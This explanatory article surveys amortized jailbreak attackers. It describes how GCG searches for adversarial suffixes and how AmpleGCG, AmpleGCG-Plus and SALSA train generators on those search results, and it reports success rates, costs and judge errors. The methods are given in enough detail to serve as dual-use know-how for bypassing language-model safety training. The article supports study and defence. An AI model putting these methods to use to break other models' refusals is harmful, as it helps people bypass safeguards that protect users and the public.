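# Amortized attacker models: training a generator on the results of expensive adversarial search

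## What an amortized attacker is and when it pays off

An amortized attacker is a model trained to write inputs that make another AI model break its rules. Researchers often find such inputs with a search program that tries many candidate texts, measures how close each one comes to working, and keeps the best. One search can take minutes or hours and typically yields an attack for one request. An amortized attacker learns from the results of many searches, or from many scored attempts of its own, and then writes a new attack in seconds. It is called amortized because the long computation needed for training happens once and is spread over all later attacks. Developers want fast attackers because testing a model, or training it to resist attack, can require thousands of attacks. The same speed would also help anyone who wanted to misuse a model.

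### Attacks, judges and success rates

The target model is the model under attack. In most of this work it is a large language model, which reads and writes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking by the attacker's aim. In a jailbreak, the attacker is typically the user, who controls the input and wants forbidden content. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or document that an AI agent reads while working for its user. The agent then follows those instructions, for instance by sending an email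 the user never asked for.

Many jailbreaks leave the request unchanged and add a string after it, called an adversarial suffix. Some suffixes look like gibberish and others like ordinary English.

A judge decides whether an attack worked. The simplest judge is a list of stock refusal phrases. If the reply contains none of them, the attack counts as a success. A stricter judge is another language model that reads the reply. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored attacks on a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, both ways. The success rate was 93.3% with the phrase list and 62.6% with GPT-4o as the judge. Language-model judges make mistakes too. Hofer and colleagues compared one with a program that checked whether the agent had carried out the planted instruction. On Qwen3-4B, the judge flagged every real success, but only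 52.3% of the attacks it flagged had worked. A bad judge can harm both the training and the evaluation of a trained attacker, since its verdicts often select the training examples as well as score the finished model.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests on which an attack works, and ASR@k is the share on which at least one of k attempts works. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance, ASR@1 would be 10% and ASR@10 would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Real attempts at the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so the increase is usually smaller, but it can still be large. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, one method succeeded against GPT-5 on 4.7% of tries, but it succeeded at least once on 30% of the test cases when the researchers ran the optimization four times and tried each result six times.

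A trained attacker needs little compute for each extra attempt. Ten attempts take ten generations, while a search method would need ten searches. Comparing one method's ASR@10 with another's ASR@1 therefore mixes differences in attack quality with differences in compute per attempt.

### How GCG searches, and why it is slow

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, is the search behind much of the work on trained attackers. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced it with a modest goal: make the target model begin its reply by agreeing. A model that has started to agree tends to go on and answer. For a request x, a suffix s and an agreeing opening y, GCG looks for the suffix with the lowest loss

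L(x, s) = −log p(y | x, s)

where p is the probability that the target model assigns to y after reading x and s.

Searching for an adversarial suffix is hard because text is discrete. A program can't change a token slightly, as it can a pixel's brightness, and a 20-token suffix has far too many possible values to try them all. GCG changes one token at a time. At each step, it uses the gradient of the loss to estimate roughly how much each possible replacement at each position would help. It shortlists the most promising replacements, draws a random batch from the shortlist, and runs the target model on every resulting suffix to get the true loss. It then keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and repeats the process.

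Those runs of the target model account for most of the computation, and the search starts from scratch for each new request. The 2023 experiments evaluated 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 evaluations for one suffix. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, recorded 122 hours of GCG search for 100 requests, more than an hour each. Hofer and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours per injection on an H200, a data-center GPU.

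Zou and colleagues searched for a universal suffix, a single string that worked on 25 requests at once, and then reused it on 100 other requests. It succeeded on 84% of them against Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023. Reusing a suffix spreads the compute for one search over many requests, but the suffix doesn't adapt to each request, and a developer who learns of it can block it.

### Learning the map from request to attack

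An amortized attacker keeps the reuse and lets the attack vary with the request. The general idea is older than its use on language models. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, considers families of problems of the form

y*(x) = the y that minimizes f(y; x)

where x is the context, f is the objective and y*(x) is the solution. For a suffix attack, x is the request, y the suffix and f a loss like GCG's. An ordinary solver works out y*(x) afresh for every x. An amortized method trains a model ŷ(x) to predict the solution directly, which can work because related problems tend to have related solutions. The name comes from research on variational inference, a method for approximating probability distributions. In an example that Amos gives from that field, a solver takes 8 seconds on a batch of 1,024 problems, and a trained network produces answers of the same quality in 0.4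 milliseconds.

There are two main ways to train the model. Regression-based learning, as Amos calls it, teaches it to imitate solutions that a search has already found, by minimizing the average distance between ŷ(x) and y*(x). Objective-based learning minimizes the average value of f(ŷ(x); x), the objective evaluated on the model's own outputs, and doesn't need solutions from a search.

Imitation is simple once the solutions exist, and it does not need the target model during training, but finding the solutions takes most of the computation. Amos also warns that imitation has difficulty when a problem has many good solutions, as jailbreaking does, because a model trained toward the average of two good answers may produce neither. This is less of a problem for language models than for models with a single output, because language models produce a probability distribution, and training can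 raise the probability of several different attacks on the same request. The imitation loss also measures resemblance to known solutions and ignores the attack objective, so a copy of a working suffix with one wrong token scores well in training but may fail against the target.

Training an attacker on the objective requires no solved examples and accepts any attack that works. It does require feedback from the target model throughout training. It also works best when gradients can flow from the objective back into the attacker, which discrete tokens prevent. Researchers can instead use reinforcement learning, where the attacker writes an attempt, a judge scores it, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The attacker may get stuck in a local optimum, where it finds one trick and repeats it. Some systems combine training on the objective with imitation of solved examples. AdvPrompter,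 for example, imitates suffixes that a short search has just improved.

Amos also distinguishes fully amortized models, which don't use the objective after training, from semi-amortized ones, which still run some optimization for each new problem. A related compromise is to use the trained model's output as the starting point for an ordinary search.

### The break-even point

Training pays off only after the attacker model has replaced enough searches. The number of attacks at which the two costs meet is

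N = training cost / (search cost per attack − generation cost per attack)

Suppose training takes 20 hours, a search takes 20 minutes and a generation takes 2 seconds. In seconds, the break-even point is N = 72,000 / (1,200 − 2), or about 60 attacks. These figures are close to real ones. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus et al., 2024) reports average training times of about 16 hours for target models with 7 billion parameters and 20 hours for those with 13 billion. Its attacker model writes a suffix in one or two seconds, while earlier methods take 20 minutes to several hours. However, the training ran on two GPUs. If each search used only one, the break-even point in GPU-hours would be about 120 attacks.

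The number of attacks needed to make up for the training time depends far more on how long a search takes than on how long a generation takes. If a search takes 1.5 hours, the figure from Hofer and colleagues, a generator makes up for 20 hours of training after about 13 attacks.

The training cost must include the cost of collecting the training data, and headline comparisons can leave it out. Liao and Sun set the 122 hours of GCG search for 100 requests against 6 minutes for their trained generator, which wrote 200 suffixes for each request in that time. Before training it, they had run searches on 445 requests, among them 56 that they later reused as hard test cases because the search had failed on them. At the same speed, all 445 searches would take about 540 hours. If the training data come from M searches, the formula becomes

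N ≈ M + (cost of the training run itself / search cost per attack)

as long as generation is nearly free. An attacker model built from 445 searches therefore has to replace more than 445 further searches before it saves anything. The sum is kinder to a team that already had the search results for some other purpose, and the searches also leave behind usable attacks on the original requests. AdvPrompter's 20 hours already include its searches, because they take place inside the training loop.

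The formula also treats every attack as equally good. Dividing the time per attack by the success rate for each method corrects for this, but the effect can be small. If only one generated attack in ten works, each success takes 20 seconds of generation instead of 2, and N rises from 60 to 61, not counting the time needed to run and judge the extra attempts. Fast generation makes up for a low success rate, except on requests where the attacker model never succeeds however many attempts it makes. A slow search may still be worthwhile for those requests.

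A team also has to reach N before the attacker model goes out of date, because developers update their models and attacks learned against one version may fail against the next. Teams have a strong reason to train an attacker if they need thousands of attacks in each round of safety training, but little reason if they are testing one fixed model on 50 requests.

### From image classifiers to language models

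The first trained attackers worked on images. An adversarial example is an image with small changes that cause a classifier to mislabel it, and in the mid-2010s the strongest methods ran a separate optimization for every image. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a neural network to make the changes in a single pass. One part of the loss kept the new image close to the original, and the other pushed the classifier towards a chosen wrong label. This objective-based training was straightforward because pixels are continuous and gradients could pass through the frozen classifier into the attacking network.

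The attack networks fooled the handwritten-digit classifier they were trained against 82.5% of the time, but fooled four other classifiers only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time. The rate was 15.7% for one that differed from the original only in its random starting weights. This was early evidence that a trained attacker can go out of date quickly.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a second network that pushed the altered images to look realistic. Their system, AdvGAN, produced 1,000 adversarial images in under 0.01 seconds, while optimization took more than three hours. They noted that the generator needed extra training time. In their table of running times, a cruder one-step gradient method took 0.06 seconds for the same 1,000 images, so amortization saved little time over it. If the generator took an hour to train, it would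 have to produce some 70 million images to recover that hour. Its advantage over the one-step method had to come from better attacks and from needing no access to the classifier after training.

AdvGAN could also attack a classifier whose internals were hidden by training against a copy built from the classifier's predictions. With a fixed copy, it succeeded against one digit classifier 30.7% of the time. When Xiao and colleagues kept updating the copy on the generator's latest outputs, the rate rose to 93.4%.

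Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) applied trained attackers to chatbots in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to write questions for a chatbot built on the same model, and a classifier to flag offensive replies. They first sampled 500,000 questions from an untuned Gopher, without any compute-intensive search, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

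The researchers first trained the question writer by imitation, fine-tuning it on the questions that had worked. They then used reinforcement learning, with the classifier's score as the reward and a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of the questions succeeded, but 78% of those test questions contained the word "invisible". This narrowing to one successful theme is called mode collapse. A stronger penalty reduced the success rate but preserved more variety, and at one setting the questions were about as difficult and diverse as those of paid human testers.

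### How well the search still works

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that GCG, running a separate search for each request, succeeded on 99% of requests against Vicuna-7B and 56% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes made on open models also transferred to models they were not made for. Trying several suffixes per request succeeded on 86.6% of requests against GPT-3.5, 46.9% against GPT-4 and 2.1% against Claude 2.

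Later work has not always reproduced such numbers. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published GCG success rates for Llama-2-7B from 23.7% to 88%. Part of the spread comes from mixing two settings, since the 88% is for a universal suffix tested on the requests used to find it, and the 23.7% is for separate searches. The paper's own version of GCG did little better than the bare request on Gemma and Llama-3.1. The paper suggests three possible reasons: the method is random, the program stopped searches early when they stalled, and developers have probably trained newer models against well-known attacks.

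GCG mostly fails against newer models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports single-try success rates of 97% on Vicuna, 12.67% on GPT-4o and 1.33% on Claude Sonnet 4. Tan and colleagues, with GPT-4o as the judge, found rates of 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They attribute the drop to model size, but the models also come from different developers. Their search was also small, with 100 candidates over 200 steps, less than a tenth of the 2023 budget. On requests for harmful code, the rate against GPT-OSS-20B was higher, at 12.3%.

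The pattern is similar for prompt injection. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, GCG succeeded 23 to 24% of the time on Qwen3-4B. The suffixes that worked on Qwen succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A search called TAP, in which one language model writes and revises readable injections for another, succeeded about 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B. It took 0.6 hours per run, compared with 1.5 for GCG, and needed no access to the target's internals. When the researchers replaced GCG's gradient-guided proposals with random ones, the success rate did not fall, so at least in that setting, GCG's results seem to come from the number of candidates it tests.

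Better algorithms can still make attacks much more successful on models whose weights are public. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents started with a library of existing attack programs and devised new ones under a fixed computing budget. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safety model, the best new attack succeeded on 80% of dangerous-weapons requests that were not used to develop it, compared with at most 50% for existing methods.

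When an attacker is trained by imitation, only successful attacks make useful examples, so the search's success rate affects how long it takes to collect them. At a success rate of 4% and 20 minutes per search, each example takes 25 searches on average, or more than eight hours. Reinforcement learning doesn't need these searches, but it does need some early successes, because the attacker model can't learn if the judge scores every attempt at zero.

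## AmpleGCG: learning from every successful suffix a search finds

A GCG search tests many suffixes and returns only the one with the lowest loss. Liao and Sun found that this suffix often fails, while many of the discarded ones work. In 2024 they used these discarded but successful suffixes to train AmpleGCG, a language model that writes suffixes for a given request.

### Why the lowest loss can fail

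GCG's loss is low when the target model is likely to begin its reply with a particular agreeing sentence. For an opening y of n tokens, the loss is a sum with one term per token:

L(x, s) = −log p(y₁ | x, s) − log p(y₂ | x, s, y₁) − … − log p(yₙ | x, s, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every term after the first takes the earlier tokens of the opening as given. In a real conversation the model has to produce the first token itself, and if that token starts a refusal, the low values of the later terms don't matter.

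Suppose the opening has ten tokens. With one suffix, the target model gives the first token a probability of 5% and each of the other nine 99%. The loss is about 3.1, but the model will probably begin with a word such as "Sorry" and refuse. With another suffix, the first token has a probability of 60% and each later token 70%. The loss is higher, about 3.7, but the model will probably start by agreeing and can then help in slightly different words. GCG would keep the first suffix and discard the second because it selects for lower loss.

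Liao and Sun found that when low-loss suffixes failed on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the target token was at or near the top of the model's ranking of possible next tokens from the second position on. At the first position, it ranked much lower. Giving the first few tokens more weight in the loss did not solve the problem. Suffixes with a lower loss were still more likely to work.

They then kept every candidate that GCG had sampled and tried them all on 30 requests. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the lowest-loss suffix succeeded on 20% of the requests, and at least one candidate succeeded on 77%. Each request with at least one success had about 12,300 working suffixes on average. On Vicuna-7B, a model with weaker safety training, the rate rose from 93% to 100%. The Llama-2 comparison is between one attempt and well over 100,000, so it doesn't show a better attack for the same number of attempts. It does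 show that a search produces many working suffixes, which anyone can collect by running the target model on each candidate and judging the reply.

Later work supports the point about selection. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) improved several GCG variants by running many short searches and choosing among the results using other measures as well as the average loss.

### From discarded candidates to a generator

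Liao and Sun call their method overgenerate-then-filter. For each request, they ran a GCG search and saved all the candidate suffixes. They then ran the target model on the request with each candidate attached, and checked the replies with a list of refusal phrases and with Beaver-Cost, a model that scores text for harmfulness. They added a candidate to the pool only if both checks classified it as a success.

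The requests came from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. Liao and Sun searched for suffixes on 445 of them. For 127, no candidate suffix worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The other 318 had successful suffixes for both Llama-2 and Vicuna, and the generator was trained on those 318 requests. The training data therefore had no examples for the requests that were hardest to solve by search.

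A request could have thousands of successful suffixes, but many were near copies because all the candidates at one GCG step are small edits of the same string. To get more variety, the researchers divided the range of losses for each request into 100 intervals and drew suffixes from the intervals in turn, up to 200 per request. This gave 58,111 pairs of request and suffix for Llama-2. On validation requests, however, the method did about as well as drawing suffixes at random.

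The last step used the imitation approach. The researchers applied ordinary fine-tuning to Llama-2-7B, the base model without chat training, so that it would write the suffix after reading the request.

AmpleGCG needs to try many suffixes per request. On 100 test requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat, it succeeded on 83% with 50 suffixes, 93% with 100 and 99% with 200. Only about 11 of the 200 suffixes worked on a typical request, so a single suffix had roughly a 5% chance of working.

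The result also depended on how suffixes were drawn from the generator. AmpleGCG uses group beam search, which builds many suffixes in parallel and penalizes each one for repeating the choices of the others. Ordinary beam search, which looks for the most probable suffixes, reached 94% with 200 attempts. It found almost three times as many working suffixes per request, but they were concentrated on the easier requests. Random sampling reached 91%, and 1,000 draws contained only 208 different suffixes.

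### How it compares with plain GCG

In the same test, a separate GCG search for each request succeeded on 1% of requests, against 99% for AmpleGCG. This gap greatly overstates the generator's advantage, because AmpleGCG had 200 attempts to GCG's one. In addition, 56 of the 100 test requests came from the 127 on which the search had already failed, so a separate search was bound to fail on them.

| Method | Attempts per request | All 100 test requests | The 56 hard requests |
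|---|---|---|---|
| Separate GCG search, lowest-loss suffix | 1 | 1% | 0% |
| Separate GCG search, all candidates | about 192,000 | 16% | 0% |
| Universal GCG search, lowest-loss suffix | 1 | 39% | 27% |
| Universal GCG search, best suffixes along the way | 257 | 94% | 80% |
| AmpleGCG | 100 | 93% | 96% |
| AmpleGCG | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

Choosing hard requests was a reasonable way to test whether the generator could go beyond its training data, and it could. But that choice makes the test set unsuitable for measuring how well separate searches work. All 16 of their successes came from the other 44 requests, a success rate of 36% on those requests.

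The universal search, which looks for one suffix that works on many requests, is a fairer comparison. Liao and Sun saved the best suffix at each step, 257 in all. Trying all 257 succeeded on 94% of the test requests, against 99% for AmpleGCG with the same number of attempts. On the 56 hard requests, the universal suffixes reached 80%. The 94% and 80% figures can't both be right, since 80% of 56 leaves 11 failures and 94% of 100 leaves only six. On MaliciousInstruct, a separate set of 100 requests phrased as questions, the universal suffixes reached 80% and AmpleGCG reached 99% with 200 attempts. AmpleGCG's real lead is therefore between 5 and 20 percentage points.

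The universal suffixes were individually stronger. On each request they broke, about 30 of the 257 worked, compared with 12 of AmpleGCG's 257. AmpleGCG broke more requests because its suffixes differed more from one another and so less often failed on the same requests.

The universal search was also much faster, taking six hours compared with roughly 540 for collecting AmpleGCG's training data. The extra computation gave AmpleGCG wider coverage and a supply of new suffixes, which a developer can't block with a fixed list. None of the suffixes AmpleGCG generated for the test requests appeared among the candidates GCG had saved for those requests.

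Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, tested how far repeated attempts alone can raise a success rate. They sent Llama-2-7B-Chat 160 requests with no attack added and sampled 50 replies to each, with the sampling set to be very random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests, although many of the requests were mild. Liao and Sun always took the target model's most likely next token, so repeating a request in their tests would have produced the same reply. An attacker who can sample several replies can just repeat the request, and a trained generator should have to do better than that.

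### What improved the generator

*AmpleGCG-Plus* (Kumar, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used the data from the first project to test three choices in this pipeline: the pretrained base model, the small sample of suffixes and the lenient filter. The scores below are for 100 attempts per request against Llama-2-7B-Chat, as judged by Beaver-Cost.

| Starting point | Filter for training data | Training pairs | ASR@100 |
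|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Beaver-Cost | 58,111 | 78% |
| Random weights | Beaver-Cost | 6.64 million | 74% |
| Pretrained Llama-2-7B | Beaver-Cost | 58,111 | 93% |
| Pretrained Llama-2-7B | Beaver-Cost | 6.64 million | 96% |
| Pretrained Llama-2-7B | HarmBench classifier | 5.05 million | 99% |

Pretraining made the largest difference, 15 points on the small data set and 22 on the full one. This is a little surprising, because the suffixes are gibberish and a model pretrained on ordinary text has seen little like them. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model is better at grouping similar requests and can match each group with the kinds of suffix that work on it. Even so, a model that started from random weights reached 78%. Much of the task evidently requires no knowledge of language, which fits the success of universal suffixes that don't depend on the request.

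Training on all the successful suffixes instead of a sample raised the pretrained model's score by three points and lowered the score of the model that started untrained by four. Every model trained for three passes over its data, so those given the full set also processed 114 times as many examples in total. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of new suffixes from the effect of longer training.

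For the last comparison, the researchers filtered the training data with a stricter judge than Beaver-Cost, a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark. It rejected about 1.59 million pairs, or 24% of the data, and the generator's success rate rose from 96% to 99%. The rise is interesting because Beaver-Cost still did the scoring, so training on the HarmBench classifier's selections gave the generator no obvious advantage.

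The three-point differences are small. Kumar and colleagues describe a validation set of 50 requests, but scores of 93% and 99% aren't possible with 50 requests, so the set must have been another size. If it had 100 requests, each of these gains comes from only three requests and could easily be due to chance. The effect of pretraining is too large to explain that way.

### How judge errors get into the training data

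A lenient filter does more harm when successes are rare. Let p be the share of candidates that truly succeed, t the share of true successes that the judge accepts, and f the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The purity of the training set, meaning the share of accepted pairs that are genuine, is

purity = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 candidate suffixes (1%) truly succeed, and a judge correctly accepts 950 of them (95%). If it also wrongly accepts 2% of the 99,000 failures, it adds 1,980 bad suffixes, and only about 32% of the training set is genuine, even though the judge is right almost 98% of the time. If it wrongly accepts only 0.2% of the failures, it adds 198 bad suffixes, and about 83% of the training set is genuine.

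Missed successes matter much less. If the judge caught only half of the true successes and still accepted 0.2% of failures, it would keep 500 genuine suffixes and the purity would be 72%. The training set would shrink by about 39%, which is acceptable when a search finds thousands of successes per request.

The 1% in this example is about the share of candidates that the judges accepted in Liao and Sun's test of separate searches. The share was higher in the training collection. If each of the 445 searches there also produced about 192,000 candidates, Beaver-Cost accepted nearly 8% of them and the HarmBench classifier about 6%. If the HarmBench classifier was always right, Beaver-Cost wrongly accepted about 2% of the failures, as in the example, but about 76% of the training set it selected were genuine successes because successes were more common.

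The formula uses one error rate for all failures, but real judges err more on some kinds of failure than others. On 84 of the 100 test requests, the judges accepted none of the roughly 192,000 candidates per request, so their error rate on plain refusals must be close to zero. Their mistakes are concentrated in replies that neither refuse nor help. Kumar and colleagues print several that Beaver-Cost accepted. In one, the target model ignored the request and explained a fragment of code from the suffix. In another, it listed words it was not allowed to use. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that gibberish suffixes may be especially likely to produce such confused replies. A generator trained on those suffixes learns to confuse the target model as well as to jailbreak it.

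Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different errors from the first. If two judges each accepted 2% of failures, caught 95% of successes and made their errors independently, the purity in the example would rise from 32% to about 96%, but it would not rise at all if they made the same errors. Human checks suggest that judges share many errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges, including the HarmBench classifier, with thousands of human labels on replies to GCG and other attacks. It reports that the judges were only slightly more accurate than chance on average, and that they sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. The human raters had labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This makes the test harder than judging replies in general, but a second judge in a filter also receives only replies that the first has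 accepted.

Other audits found automatic judges more accurate. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters settled on a clear label for 132 replies, and GPT-4o matched 103 of those labels (78%). The sample deliberately included many replies on which automatic judges disagreed, so the 78% figure too probably understates their everyday accuracy.

Judges can also miss harmful compliance. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave the same 900 replies to eight judges, and the share they labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The small models among them tended to call a harmful answer evasive when it was framed as fiction or history. On a second set of 900 replies, Llama-3.1-8B labelled none as compliance, while the reference judge labelled 128. Filtering with such a judge would keep the training set fairly free of failed attacks, but it would also remove whole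 styles of successful attack.

### Stricter scoring and harder targets

Judge errors also inflate the final score, and more attempts make this worse. If a judge wrongly accepted 0.2% of failures at random, 200 failed attempts would produce at least one false success on 33% of requests. Real errors are less random, but the effect appears in AmpleGCG's results. Kumar and colleagues rescored the original generator, requiring Beaver-Cost and the HarmBench classifier to agree. Its success rate fell from 99% to 90% with 200 attempts and from 93% to 81% with 100. The rate for AmpleGCG-Plus, trained on the full data with the stricter filter, fell less, from 99% to 95% with 200 attempts and from 96% to 90% with 100.

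Under the two judges, the new generator led by five points with 200 attempts and nine with 100. Some of that lead may come from the HarmBench classifier, which was also used to select the training data for AmpleGCG-Plus. The lead was larger on MaliciousInstruct, where the success rate with 100 attempts rose from 79% to 96%.

Human raters were less impressed by the responses the attacks obtained. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) compared AmpleGCG-Plus with its own generator. With 100 attempts, AmpleGCG-Plus succeeded on 99% of requests against Llama-2-13B-Chat and on all of them against Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, all models from 2023. Four raters then read 20 of the Mistral-7B responses that had been judged successful and scored them an average of 3.6 out of 5 for relevance and 3.8 for harmfulness. Many were only loosely related to the request or contained little usable content. The sample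 is small and comes from a competing project, but the result matches the errors that Kumar and colleagues found in Beaver-Cost.

The generators' success varied widely on models they had not been trained against. A version of AmpleGCG trained on suffixes for Vicuna never succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat in 100 attempts per request, while one trained on suffixes for Llama-2 succeeded on 57% of requests against Vicuna. To attack closed models, Liao and Sun ran GCG against four open models at once and trained only on suffixes that worked on all of them. Kumar and colleagues enlarged this data set from 23,420 pairs to about five million. With 200 attempts on 50 requests, generators trained on either data set succeeded on more than 90% of requests against the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5. The larger data set raised the success rate from 6% to 12% against GPT-4 (three more requests) and from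 16% to 18% against GPT-4o (one more). The choice of source models mattered at least as much as the quantity of data. When Rajput and Subramanyam trained AmpleGCG-Plus only on suffixes for Llama-2-13B-Chat, it succeeded on 1% of requests against GPT-4o. Adding suffixes for Vicuna and another open model raised this to 22%. All of these results are for models from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

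Kumar and colleagues also tried AmpleGCG-Plus on a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat protected by circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model to divert its internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. With 200 attempts per request, the generator broke none of the 100 test requests. On all 520 AdvBench requests, including those the generator had trained on, it broke 10. In about 104,000 attempts it found 65 working suffixes, 22 of which were copies of suffixes in its training data. The generator had learned only from attacks on the unprotected model, so the test measures how well old attacks carry over to a new defence. Kumar and colleagues mention running the search against the protected model and training on the successes as a next step, but they did not try it. With successes this rare, the filter would have to be extremely strict. At a true success rate of 0.06%, even a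 judge that wrongly accepted only 0.2% of failures would produce a training set in which fewer than a quarter of the suffixes worked.

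## SALSA: sampling suffixes without seeing the request

AmpleGCG takes a request as input and generates suffixes for it. The request may add little, because universal suffixes work on many requests without being tailored to any of them. In November 2026, Rajput and Subramanyam published SALSA, which generates suffixes without using the request. It learns the distribution of a collection of GCG suffixes and samples new ones at random, and an attacker can add any of them to any request. In Amos's notation, AmpleGCG learns a solution ŷ(x) for each request x, while SALSA learns a single distribution of suffixes that doesn't depend on x.

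### Whether a suffix has to fit its request

A suffix can succeed because it is strong, because the request is easy, or because the suffix suits that particular request. Reading the request helps a generator only if the fit between suffix and request matters, since a strong suffix is useful for any request and a hard request is hard for every suffix.

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) measured how often suffixes optimized for one request work on others. They ran GCG 1,200 times against Gemma-2-2B, each time for a single request, and tried the resulting suffixes on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%. In a smaller test on three models, the average suffix worked on 11% of requests to Gemma-2-2B, 35% to Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2% to Llama-3.1-8B.

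They also found a likely reason why a suffix can work with little tailoring to the request. A few fixed tokens separate the user's message from the model's reply, and the reply depends heavily on what the model computes at those tokens. Successful GCG suffixes dominated that computation, while the request contributed unusually little. Blocking the flow of information from the suffix to those tokens made the attacks fail almost every time. The suffixes that dominated most also tended to work on more requests (rank correlation 0.55).

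*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar division. Across models, success was most strongly linked to how far a suffix pushed the target's internal state away from refusal. On some models the request also mattered a lot, because some requests evoked refusal more strongly than others. This mostly reflects how hard a request is to attack, which a generator can't change by reading the request.

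A single suffix can also work better than suffixes tailored to each input when the target isn't a chatbot. *FlipJev* (2026) attacked decision models, which return a fixed type of answer about a document. One universal suffix per dataset flipped the answer on 114 of 264 unseen documents (43%), while a neutral note flipped none. In one comparison, the universal suffix flipped the answer on 63% of unseen documents, compared with 5% for a separate search on each document.

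### How the generator works

SALSA is a variational autoencoder (VAE). *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) introduced this design, and *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015) adapted it to text. An encoder network reads a suffix s and outputs a mean and a variance for each number in a latent code z, a list of numbers that summarizes the suffix. These means and variances define a distribution over possible codes, q(z | s). During training, a code is drawn from this distribution, and a decoder network turns it back into a suffix, one token at a time.

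Training maximizes

E[log p(s | z)] − β · KL(q(z | s) ‖ p(z))

averaged over the training suffixes. The first part is the reconstruction term. It is high when the decoder gives the original suffix a high probability after receiving its code. The second part is the regularizing term. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the cloud of codes differs from p(z), a standard bell curve in every dimension, and β sets how much that difference counts. SALSA uses β = 1.

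After training, the program writes new suffixes without the encoder, by drawing a random code from the bell curve and decoding it. The regularizing term makes this possible. Without it, the training suffixes could occupy tiny, scattered regions of the code space, and a random code would usually land where the decoder had learned nothing. But if the regularizing term dominates completely, every suffix gets the same cloud, so the code carries no information and the decoder learns to ignore it, as *Improved Variational Autoencoders for Text Modeling using Dilated Convolutions* (2017) explains. SALSA uses a variant designed to prevent this collapse, from *A Stable Variational Autoencoder for Text Modelling* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019).

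A collapse might do SALSA little harm, because a decoder that ignores its latent code is an ordinary language model of suffixes, which can also produce new suffixes by random sampling. Rajput and Subramanyam didn't compare SALSA with an ordinary language model trained on the same suffixes, so it is unclear how much the latent code contributes.

The training set held only 1,686 suffixes, whereas AmpleGCG-Plus was originally trained on about five million pairs. The suffixes came from the collection that Ben-Tov and colleagues had released: 1,274 were made for Gemma-2-2B, 299 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 113 for Llama-3.1-8B. Rajput and Subramanyam removed starting strings and duplicates, but kept unfinished suffixes from the middle of each search as well as the final ones. The collection includes a harmfulness score for each attack, but the filtering they describe kept all the remaining suffixes, whether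 or not the attack had worked.

None of the three source models was a test target, but training and testing were not fully separate. One target, Llama-2-13B-Chat, is an earlier model in the same series as Llama-3.1, and SALSA's token representation started from that of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

### Results on older models

Rajput and Subramanyam tested SALSA on 100 AdvBench requests that were not used to make the training suffixes. They counted an attack as a success if the judge, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, flagged at least one reply.

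| Target model | GCG, one suffix | AmpleGCG-Plus, 100 suffixes | SALSA, 100 suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 22% | 99% | 96% |
| Vicuna-7B | 21% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not tested | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 22% | 45% |

SALSA's lead over GCG comes from the number of attempts. A single SALSA suffix succeeded on 5% of requests against Llama-2-13B-Chat, compared with 22% for GCG, which had the advantage of searching on that model.

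GPT-4o is the only target that clearly separates the two generators. The 22% is for the better of two versions of AmpleGCG-Plus, trained on suffixes for several models. The 23-point gap doesn't show that ignoring the request helps, because the generators also differ in their networks and training suffixes. As a control, drawing 100 suffixes at random from SALSA's training set, with no generator, succeeded on 32% of requests. About 10 points of the lead therefore came from a better collection of suffixes, and 13 from SALSA itself. With 100 requests, the 13-point difference falls just short of the usual 5% significance level (p ≈ 0.06 in a standard test that treats the two sets of results as separate samples).

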